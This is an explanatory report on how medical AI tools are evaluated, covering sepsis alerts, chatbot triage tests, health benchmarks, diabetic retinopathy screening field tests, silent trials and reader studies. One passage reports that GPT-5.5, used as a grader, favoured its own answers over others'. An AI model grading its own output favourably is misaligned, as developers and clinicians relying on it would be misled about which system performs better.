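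Early antibiotics and fluids can save patients with sepsis, so an alert is most useful if it comes before doctors have noticed the problem. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether a sepsis prediction model's alerts came that early. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, including 3,766 in which the patient developed sepsis. They gave each hospitalisation the highest score the model had produced up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. They calculated sensitivity and positive predictive value at the hospital's own alert threshold of six.

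| Predictions that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The sign of suspicion was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement. When Kamran and colleagues used the blood culture order alone as the cut-off, AUROC was 0.53. When they used the first of any of the four orders, AUROC was 0.47, no better than chance, and only 5% of alerts were correct. Since 4.9% of all hospitalisations involved sepsis, an alert gave staff almost no information.

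Journalists and commentators have often misreported these results as percentages of accuracy. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, writes that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, and that the figure fell to 63% and then 53%. The 87% comes from an AUROC of 0.87, which is not a share of patients. Even when every prediction up to discharge was counted, the model flagged 79% of the patients with sepsis, and about five out of six alerts were false.

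The late predictions look good because clinicians had usually acted by then. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, they ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to Becker's Hospital Review.

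Early prediction is also harder, so reliance on doctors probably doesn't explain the whole fall in AUROC. Records held a median of 22 orders at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. With the earlier cut-off, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model, so much of the fall may have come from having less data. The scoring rule could also have contributed, because a patient who developed sepsis within hours had little time to reach a high score before the cut-off, while a patient who never developed it could have days.

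An Epic spokesperson, quoted in Becker's, replied that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and published good results for patients. A retrospective test cannot rule out such results, but this one makes it unlikely, at least at Michigan, that they would come from alerts finding patients nobody had suspected.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital tunes on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, using data collected after it went live. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, so the new version does not share the main weakness of the old one. Wong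 and colleagues note, however, that its AUROC was generally lower than published figures for some other systems, such as TREWS. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still had the original.

The new model's results also depend on whether investigators count patients or individual scores. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis at some point in their stay. A nurse who sees an alert may instead want to know whether the patient will develop sepsis in the next few hours. Only 2% to 4% of individual scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours, so staff would have to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one such case. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another.

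Excluding patients from a test can leave out some of the hardest cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the new model's scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases, so the AUROC of 0.82 there covers only 70% of the sepsis cases the hospital has to treat.

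### Learning from what clinicians do

Epic's first model was an example of a wider problem. Statisticians use the word **leakage** when a model is tested with information that would not have existed at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code entered a week later. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can depend on doctors' suspicions even without leakage. If a doctor orders a lactate test at two o'clock, a model may legitimately use that order at three. But the order exists only because someone was already worried, and checking the timestamps won't reveal that.

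The best evidence of how well a model can predict from such clues comes from an older paper that Yang and colleagues cite, *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021). It used billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. These records list what staff did on the first day, such as ordering a chest X-ray or giving aspirin, but contain no test results, vital signs or doctors' notes. The researchers added basic facts about the patient and the hospital, trained models to predict three outcomes, and compared the results with those of published models that had used full medical records.

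| Outcome | AUROC from billing records | AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The comparison is not exact, because the full-record models came from two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data, while the billing models sometimes had less than one. Similar scores also don't prove that the two kinds of model used the same information, since a patient's blood pressure might carry much of the same information as the doctor's reaction to it. But the billing models show how well a model can score without any measurements of the patient's body. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that a model should beat these scores before anyone claims it can guide decisions about individual patients.

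A model that bases its predictions on doctors' actions can also mislead them. Suppose a doctor orders a troponin test, which detects damage to the heart, and the result is normal. The doctor stops worrying, but a model that has learned to associate the order with heart attacks may still report a high risk. The doctor might then order more tests to find out why.

Yang and colleagues recommend that investigators decide in advance when in a patient's care the tool will be used, choose a recorded sign that clinicians have recognised the problem, and score only the predictions made before that sign. Investigators should then repeat the analysis with other plausible signs, because a doctor may be worried long before writing anything down. The fall in AUROC with an earlier cut-off doesn't measure how much the model relied on doctors, because moving the cut-off also changes which patients remain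 in the test and how common the outcome is among them.

This dependence matters most when another hospital adopts the model. If a model's score rises only after staff order an unplanned blood test, it will be weakest in hospitals where overworked staff order few such tests, and those hospitals may need the help most.

### Shortcuts in images, late labels and easy cases

Image models can learn to rely on features that are not signs of disease. Suppose that 80% of the lung cancer patients in a hospital's archive had their X-rays on an old portable machine, compared with 10% of the healthy ones. A model that classified X-rays only by machine would have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Testing it on X-rays from the same archive that were held back from training would not reveal the mistake, because they contain the same pattern. At a hospital with only one type of machine, the model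 would flag either every patient or none.

Such a clue is called a shortcut feature, and a patient's traits can be one. Mirugwe describes work from 2024 in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that popular models for reading chest X-rays could predict a patient's race, sex and age from the image better than humans can. The models had also learned to use these traits to predict disease, because the two were correlated in the training data. In other settings the correlation may not hold, and the model then makes more mistakes about some groups of patients than others. Investigators can look for such shortcuts by reporting results separately for each group and by testing on X-rays from other hospitals.

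The reference standard can also be wrong or come too late. Many sepsis models learn from Sepsis-3, a definition that combines signs of organ damage with signs that doctors suspected infection. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. A model that perfectly predicted the Sepsis-3 time four hours ahead would get a perfect score in a retrospective test, but its alert would come three hours after these clinicians would, on average, have started treatment. The delay could matter. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% rise in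 deaths.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge another fault in the Sepsis-3 labels they used. A patient counts as a case only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If doctors missed a patient's sepsis, a correct alert therefore counts as a false alarm, and no alert counts as a correct result. The labels leave out the patients who would benefit most from an alert, and a larger archive would not solve the problem.

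A test set can also contain too many easy cases. A model that finds 98% of obvious tumours and 50% of faint ones would have a sensitivity of 93% on a test set where nine in ten tumours are obvious, but 74% in a clinic where half are faint. Investigators can create this problem without meaning to, for example by dropping every film on which the radiologists disagreed. They can also inflate specificity by comparing cancer patients with healthy volunteers, who have none of the scars and infections that cause false alarms.

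### Written cases: ChatGPT Health

Case selection matters even more for language models, because investigators often write the cases themselves. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested its advice on how urgently a person should seek care. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race and sex, which gave 960 responses. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department.

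Half of the vignettes had a single correct answer. Among those, ChatGPT Health was right in 93% of responses when the patient needed to see a doctor within weeks, but in 35% when the patient could safely stay at home. In emergencies, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses (52%), advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

That 52% comes from only two illnesses, severe asthma attack (28 of the 33 errors) and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection) and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Testing only those four would have given an error rate of zero, and pooling all six illnesses would have given 17%. None of these figures estimates how often the tool misses emergencies among its users, because the researchers didn't choose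 the scenarios to match how often each illness occurs.

The test is more informative about how the tool fails. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's response mentioned the patient's rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of respiratory failure, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Unlike the textbook cases, which are emergencies as soon as someone recognises the condition, the asthma attack is an emergency because the patient is getting worse.

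Written cases also let investigators change one detail and keep everything else the same, which they can't do with real patients. In vignettes where two levels of urgency were acceptable, the advice changed in 13% of responses when the vignette included a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms, and in 3% when it didn't. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, a crisis helpline banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms, but in none when it also gave normal blood results, which have no bearing on the danger. Changing the patient's race or sex had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out a difference of several percentage points in either direction.

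The format may have made some answers worse and others better. The prompt forced ChatGPT Health to pick one of four levels, so it could not advise someone to wait but call an ambulance if their breathing got worse. But each vignette described the illness clearly, while people who use chatbots often leave out important symptoms. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17% in patients assessed with other tools. The definitions differed from study to study, so these rates don't show that the other tools are safer.

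Building test cases from records of people who sought help can make the mix of cases more realistic. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* uses assessments from Germany's medical on-call service. This method still leaves out anyone who did not contact the service. The detail in the vignettes is also limited by the service's forms, which offer fixed lists of symptoms and record many answers only in broad categories, such as age ranges.

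### Benchmarks of health questions

Developers more often test language models on benchmarks, which are large fixed sets of questions with a method for grading the answers. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) examined the contents of six public benchmarks. They used a language model to sort 18,707 questions from consumers by topic, patient and purpose. Two physicians checked a sample of 80 questions and found 97% of the labels reasonable.

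| Type of question | Share of benchmark questions | Share of US office visits to doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic disease | 5.5% | 39% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of the questions, and text copied from medical records in 0.6%. Only 4.6% of the questions clearly concerned someone over 65. Questions about self-harm and suicidal thoughts together made up less than 0.7%, so a model could mishandle all of them and lose less than one percentage point from its overall score. Most of these questions came from forum posts. Only nine of the 73 questions about suicidal thoughts were in the newer benchmarks, which include back-and-forth conversations between people and a chatbot.

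Office visits are an imperfect standard, since people may take different problems to a chatbot than to a doctor. Rajkomar and colleagues argue that a high average score provides almost no evidence about how models perform on the missing topics, but they do not show that models do worse on them. They want every benchmark to come with a description of its contents, just as clinical trial reports describe who took part.

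In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, and had a language model lightly rewrite them to protect privacy. For each question, doctors from the relevant specialty compared answers from two of four systems without knowing which system had written each answer. The systems were OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In all, 149 US physicians made 1,156 comparisons.

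OpenEvidence did best. In comparisons of accuracy, its win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate. OpenEvidence also led on 187 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark, but by a smaller margin of 14 points.

This ranking calls for caution because OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, and 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians who were emailed the survey completed it. The researchers were, however, independent of the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Feng and colleagues also discuss a study with the opposite result, in which 12 physicians at one institution rated general-purpose models above specialised tools on several measures. Its questions came from an organisation's ChatGPT account. In each study,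 the questions came from users of the kind of tool that was rated higher. The results could both be right if doctors take different questions to different tools, and a hospital would then learn most from a test on its own doctors' questions.

Feng and colleagues also checked whether language models could replace the physicians as graders, which would make such tests far cheaper. The models generally picked the same best system as the physicians but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, particularly on accuracy. A developer who used it as a grader could conclude that a new version was better when physicians would have preferred the old one.

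Even with expert graders, this kind of comparison is good evidence of which answers specialists prefer, but much weaker evidence of which tool leads to better care. An answer can win just because the other is worse, and doctors who read both on a screen don't have to treat the patient.

### Microsoft's diagnostic simulation

Most benchmarks give the model all the facts at once, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft built a simulation that includes these decisions. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis, as a panel of doctors would. Microsoft published the results in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared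 with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

In an earlier version of the test, doctors were not allowed to use textbooks, search engines or colleagues. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* (2025) reported that MAI-DxO scored 85% on that version and 21 generalists scored 19.9%. The newer comparison, which changed the rules for doctors, is fairer, and the gap is still very large. But the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, points out that specialists or teams of doctors usually handle such difficult cases, and they took no part. He also reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that Microsoft's coordination added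 a further gain. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from a good general-purpose model alone.

The study shows that MAI-DxO can get from a first complaint to a correct diagnosis much more often than a generalist working alone, if the simulation gives proper responses to its requests. This is a stronger result than a high exam score because the system had to choose what information to request. It also outperformed the generalists on the emergency cases, which shows that its ability is not limited to rare diseases.

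The hard cases can't show how often MAI-DxO would raise a false alarm. Each had a diagnosis that journal editors thought worth publishing, and none of the patients had a minor complaint, such as a headache, that would have gone away by itself. A system that is very good at finding rare diseases might also look for them in people who don't have them.

The simulation also leaves out most of the practical difficulties of diagnosis. Real patients forget when their symptoms started, blood samples go missing, and a scan that takes a moment in the simulation may take three weeks to arrange. The study compared physicians with MAI-DxO, so it did not measure how physicians perform when they use it. They might reject its correct suggestions or accept its wrong ones. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any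 effect on patients' outcomes. Microsoft has planned a study in a hospital.

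## Field tests at new sites

Retrospective tests and simulations use previously collected cases. In a field test, investigators run the model on new patients in the kind of place where clinicians will use it. The patients may be older than those in the earlier cases, the equipment may be cheaper, and a busy nurse may be operating it.

Screening for diabetic retinopathy shows how much testing at a new site can matter. The disease damages blood vessels in the retina, at the back of the eye, and can eventually cause blindness. Specialists grade the damage from photographs as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, and check for macular oedema, a swelling in the centre of the retina. Early treatment can preserve sight, but many countries have too few specialists to read everyone's photographs.

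### High scores from 2016 to 2018

In 2016, researchers tested Google's retinopathy model on stored photographs from the United States and France. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 98.1% on the US photographs at one threshold, and 97.5% and 93.4% at a lower one. The French results were almost as good.

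In 2018, a different tool, IDx-DR, became the first to get FDA clearance. Its main trial was a prospective study of 900 patients in primary care. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives its sensitivity as 87.2% and its specificity as 90.7%.

### Public clinics in northern India

Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, tested commercial retinopathy software around the city of Chandigarh. They invited five companies. One declined, and another, whose product the FDA had approved, left after an interim analysis found low specificity. The other three companies' tools read photographs of 500 eyes from 250 people with diabetes, 182 of whom came to a primary health centre and 68 to a hospital's endocrinology clinic.

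Trained optometrists took the photographs with a low-cost camera, the 3Netra Classic, that doesn't require drops to widen the pupil. Patients first sat in a dark room for at least two minutes so that their pupils would open naturally. An optometrist and an ophthalmologist graded every image independently. A senior specialist reviewed images from 56 patients on whom the two disagreed and mostly sided with the ophthalmologist, whose grades became the reference standard. By that standard, 133 of the 484 eyes with readable photographs had retinopathy.

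The study's abstract gives sensitivities of 60 to 80% and specificities of 14 to 96%, but the detailed figures show that the tool with 14% specificity caught about 98% of the diseased eyes. It flagged 446 of the 500 eyes, including 86% of the healthy ones. Only 30% of the readable eyes it flagged had retinopathy, compared with 27% of all readable eyes, so a flag gave the clinic almost no information. The best tool overall, AI-3, cleared 96% of healthy eyes but found only 68% of the diseased ones. The third tool found about 60% of the diseased eyes.

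Mirugwe writes that a retinopathy algorithm's sensitivity fell from 87% in validation to between 60 and 80% in these clinics, and attributes part of the gap to cameras that produce poorer images. That may be right, but Duggal and colleagues can't confirm the fall or the camera's effect, because they give no earlier scores for the three tools and used one camera throughout. Cheap cameras don't always lead to poor results. Brant and colleagues list two prospective tests from 2019 in which Google's model read photographs from a very similar Indian camera, with sensitivities of 89 to 93% for moderate or worse retinopathy.

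Duggal and colleagues then had AI-3's maker train it further and installed it at a community health centre in Punjab, where an optometrist photographed 343 patients in 2022. They report that sensitivity for any retinopathy rose to 99.6% while specificity fell to 64.7%. These figures are probably swapped, because the tool flagged only 124 eyes and the graders found retinopathy in 189, so its sensitivity cannot have been above 66%. The extra training does not seem to have helped the tool find more disease.

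The optometrist's skill also affected the results. Duggal and colleagues found that agreement between AI-3 and the graders rose from 0 in February to 0.71 in June, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They attribute the rise largely to better photographs. If the test had stopped after a month, the same software would have looked much worse.

### Google's system in Thailand and southern India

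Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away for review, and results could take ten weeks. Google's deep learning system could in principle return a result in less than ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at 11 Thai clinics.

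The system rejected any photograph below a set quality. MIT Technology Review's article on the fieldwork, *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), reports that nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected a photograph that they thought showed a healthy eye, and some lost time retaking or editing pictures. Slow internet connections caused further delays. At one clinic, where patients had been waiting since six in the morning, staff screened only ten people in the first two hours.

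Google's researchers changed the procedure instead of the model. Under the new rule, eye specialists review unreadable images alongside the patient's medical records, and the clinic no longer refers all of these patients automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

A deep learning system that screens for diabetic retinopathy had high accuracy in Thailand. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) covers 7,651 patients screened in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system detected sight-threatening retinopathy with 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity. Specialists checked every image, so no patient depended on the model alone. Clinics referred 31.5% of patients, a share that includes referrals for unreadable photographs and poor eyesight as well as retinopathy.

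The most recent Thai results come from Chotcomwongse, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Non-Digital, Clinical Workflows to Detect and Track Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy*. For 32 weeks, a community hospital alternated weekly between AI and human graders. The AI screened 645 patients and referred 201 of them. A specialist who reviewed the images agreed with 129 of the referrals and found five cases among the 444 patients the AI had cleared.

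Clinics in southern India had screened more than 600,000 people with Google's system when Brant and colleagues checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites. For severe or proliferative retinopathy, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%. Google and its partners ran the study and excluded images on which the three graders could not agree, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. The two percentages apply only to readable photographs. The system classed 20.9% of the sample as unreadable and the graders classed 13.1%. Because clinics also referred patients with an unreadable eye, a healthy person's chance of an unnecessary referral was well above the 4% that the specificity suggests.

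A quality check can also be too lenient. In Punjab, graders found 50 of 686 eyes unreadable, 21 of them because of cataracts, but AI-3 rejected only about four of the 50. Unlike the Thai nurses, the optometrist there rarely had to deal with rejected photographs, but patients with clouded lenses could get a result from a photograph that a person would have refused to grade.

### The silent test

In Thailand, clinicians saw the system's output from the start. A silent test is safer for patients because nobody can act on a wrong answer. It has six steps:

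1. Engineers freeze the model and its threshold.
2. They connect it to the hospital's live data, so that it receives the same files, gaps and delays as it would in ordinary use.
3. They store the output where the staff treating the patients can't see it.
4. Investigators follow the patients and record the outcomes without consulting the model's predictions.
5. They calculate the same measures as in the retrospective test, at the same threshold, and compare the two sets.
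6. They decide whether to go ahead, fix a fault and test again, or stop.

Hiding the output also protects the comparison, because a prediction that nobody sees cannot change treatment and thereby cause the outcome it predicted. Investigators can also collect practical information, and *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) recommends measuring missing data, delays and the number of alerts.

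In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would eventually need surgery. They built it on images from 294 patients, and it had an AUROC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the images. Initially, in a silent test on 150 later patients, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold.

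Kwong and colleagues first suspected that the model performed poorly because the new patients were younger and more often had the obstruction on the right. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised AUROC only to 0.51. Then they noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised AUROC to 0.85 without new training data.

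The threshold still did not suit the new patients, giving a specificity of 32%, compared with 69% in the retrospective test. Kwong and colleagues had used the 150 patients to find the fault, so they could no longer treat them as an independent test. They retrained the model on both groups and ran a second silent test on 202 patients. AUROC was 0.91, sensitivity 97% and specificity 54%. The model was raising more false alarms than the retrospective test had suggested, but a team that compared only the AUROCs would have concluded that it performed as well as before.

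Hospitals have started to use silent tests for commercial tools too. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), investigators in the UK's National Health Service hid a chest X-ray tool's output from radiologists and used the results to choose its settings and write its safety documents. But there are no formal guidelines for silent tests, according to *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Adelaide University's account of a review its researchers led. Some of the tests in the review used measures with no clinical value. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) lists two retinopathy tools on the market, SELENA+ and Medios AI, whose strongest published evidence was a silent test. Others, such as OphtAI and MONA DR, had only retrospective tests.

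### Three causes of a lower score

A model may score lower at a new site because the patients, the measurements or the definition of the disease differ. Investigators need to find out which, because each cause needs a different remedy.

| What differs | How investigators can check | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Compare people of the same age and severity at both sites | Recalibrating the model or collecting new training data |
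| Measurements | Examine the same patients with both methods | Better equipment, file handling or staff training |
| Definition of the disease | Grade the same images by both definitions | Agreeing on one definition, then scoring the model again |

Patients at a new site may differ in age, for example. Google's system rejected 32.5% of photographs of Indian patients over 60 as unreadable, and 14.9% of those of younger patients. A clinic where 70% of patients were over 60 could expect the system to reject about 27% of photographs, compared with 21% in the whole sample. Patients at a single site can also change over time. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* (2020) tested Google's system on stored images of Thai patients from two screenings two years apart. Sensitivity fell from 95.0% at the first screening to 90.1% at the second, possibly because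 patients with obvious disease had gone for treatment in between, leaving newer and fainter cases.

Problems with measurement can be much cheaper to fix. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, 31.0% of 700 patients had at least one eye that a grader could not read in photographs taken without eye drops. With drops, the figure was 11.4%. A clinic with many rejected photographs might therefore be better off buying eye drops than asking for a new model. The Indian clinics improved their photographs with dark rooms and sturdier equipment, and Kwong and colleagues only had to convert their files.

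A model can seem to perform badly because of how a study defines the disease. In one set of patients in Punjab, AI-3 found 79% of eyes with retinopathy serious enough for referral, at most 66% of eyes with any retinopathy, and 26.5% of eyes with macular oedema. For the same reason, it is unfair to compare the 68% from Chandigarh with Google's 97% in southern India, because the Chandigarh figure counts even the faintest signs of retinopathy and Google's counts only severe disease.

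Graders who share a definition may apply it differently. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) found that regional graders in Thailand's programme had an average sensitivity of 73%, ranging from 41% to 91%. If a hospital used the weakest of these graders as its reference standard, a good model would appear to raise many false alarms. People also disagree about which photographs are good enough to grade. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, one reader called 3% of images unreadable and another called 27% unreadable.

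### Who should do the testing

If a change of file format can make a model fail, a large external validation elsewhere may be a poor guide to how the model will perform at a particular clinic. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals need evidence of how a tool performs locally, and that silent tests should provide it. The Indian and Canadian results support their argument. An FDA-approved product was dropped from the study around Chandigarh because its specificity there was so low, and the kidney model failed in its developers' own hospital.

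A small clinic can't measure sensitivity by itself. In the sample from southern India, 3.7% of patients with readable photographs had severe or proliferative retinopathy, so a clinic that tested 250 such patients would expect about nine cases. Even if the model found all nine, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 66%. To see 100 cases, the clinic would need about 2,700 patients. It would also need expert graders. Brant and colleagues, who used three US ophthalmologists for each image, describe this kind of monitoring as costly.

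Clinics can share the work of testing a model. Google's partners sampled about 400 images every quarter across all users of the system, and one panel graded them. However, the 45 Indian sites averaged only about 100 patients and three severe cases each, so the system could have worked badly at one site despite a pooled sensitivity of 97%.

Small clinics can still catch the worst failures, because detecting them doesn't require many patients or a reference standard. One tool near Chandigarh flagged 89% of eyes, and the kidney model flagged all of them. A nurse who counted the flags and the rejected photographs for the first 50 patients would have noticed either problem. Such a count would not reveal a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 80%, so clinics have to rely on larger studies in similar places to detect one. It therefore makes sense for manufacturers or health ministries to pay for the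 larger studies, and for every clinic to check its first 50 patients.

### Whether care improves

Even a very good field test measures only clinical validity, so a model can do well in one without making patients better off. A silent test is also limited because nobody sees the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) notes that a silent test can suggest how a tool might help a laboratory, but can't directly show that pathologists have less work or report sooner.

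Even when clinics act on a model's output, the benefit depends on what patients do next. In Punjab, the screening programme referred 64 people. A month later, the researchers reached 28 of them by phone, and only nine had gone for a check-up, five of them to places with no eye care. Of those who had not gone, 11 said it was harvest season, an obstacle that better software would not have removed. In the Thai hospital that alternated between AI and human graders, 115 of the 129 patients with a confirmed referral attended. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Punjab figure includes people the researchers could not reach and referrals that no specialist had confirmed.

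Brant and colleagues estimate that Google's system has led to referrals for at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative retinopathy in southern India since 2019. This would be a large benefit if those people would otherwise have gone undiagnosed, but the researchers did not measure how many would have been found without the system, or how many kept their sight. At the larger hospitals, ophthalmologists examined every patient anyway, and at the vision centres they reviewed cases remotely. The system could affect referrals most at the diabetes clinics, where patients had no full eye examination.

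## Experiments with people using the AI

Most medical AI tools give their output to a person, who then decides what to do. The patient depends on the accuracy of that person's decision, which investigators cannot work out from the model's accuracy alone.

In a hypothetical example, a model is right on 80 of 100 cases, and four clinicians each see its answer before giving their own.

| Clinician | Right when the model is right (80 cases) | Right when the model is wrong (20 cases) | Total right |
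|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Accepts most advice | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Distrusts the model | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Usually knows when to disagree | 76 | 10 | 86 |

**Over-reliance** means accepting wrong advice, and **under-reliance** means rejecting correct advice. A clinician does better than the model only if they correct more errors than they introduce. The second clinician corrects six of the model's errors but introduces eight by rejecting correct answers, so the model would have done better alone.

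Investigators use two main kinds of experiment to study people using the AI. In a reader study, clinicians judge the same cases with and without the tool. In a randomised experiment on written cases, investigators randomly assign which participants get the tool. Both are quick and put no patient at risk, but they can only show whether the tool improves people's judgements.

### Reader studies

A reader study compares each clinician's performance with and without the tool, so differences in skill between clinicians matter less. The main danger is that clinicians remember cases. A pathologist who saw a slide in the morning may find the tumour faster in the afternoon, with or without help. Li and colleagues (2026) repeated orthopaedic cases on the same day and warn that recall may have affected their results. Investigators can reduce the problem by waiting several weeks between readings and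 having half the readers start with the tool.

Retamero, Gulturk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Helps Pathologists Increase Diagnostic Accuracy and Efficiency*, tested a tool trained on more than 32,000 slide images to find breast cancer in lymph nodes. The search is tedious, and pathologists miss some tumours. Three pathologists read 167 slides. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, their average sensitivity was 93.2% with the tool and 81.2% without it, and their average review time was 58 seconds per slide, compared with 129 without it.

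The difference in sensitivity had a p-value of 0.09. If the tool had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eleven, and researchers conventionally want less than one in twenty. The tool may still help, since a study with three readers could easily miss a real gain of 12 percentage points, which would be valuable. If the three pathologists had gained 2, 10 and 24 points, for example, the average would be 12, but a fourth pathologist's gain would be hard to predict. Adding slides would measure these three people more precisely but show little about others.

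Paige, which makes the tool and employs several of the study's authors, advertises a 55% reduction in reading times "while also improving their rate of detection". The figures support the claim about time, at least for these readers, but they show only that detection probably improved. A pathologist who read 50 such slides a day would spend about an hour less reading them. The study did not measure the time from biopsy to report, so it is unclear whether patients would get their reports sooner.

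An earlier study with twice as many readers found a smaller but statistically significant gain. Six pathologists reviewed 70 slides, and *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role* reports that the tool raised their sensitivity for very small tumours from 83% to 91% (p = 0.02). Pathologists using the tool were also more accurate than pathologists or the algorithm alone. The tool outlined suspicious areas on the slide, so pathologists could check its advice by looking at those areas.

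Reader studies, like retrospective tests, can leave out hard cases. *AI for pathologists* (2026), which tested another lymph-node tool, excluded slides with artefacts, poor staining or an equivocal diagnosis.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

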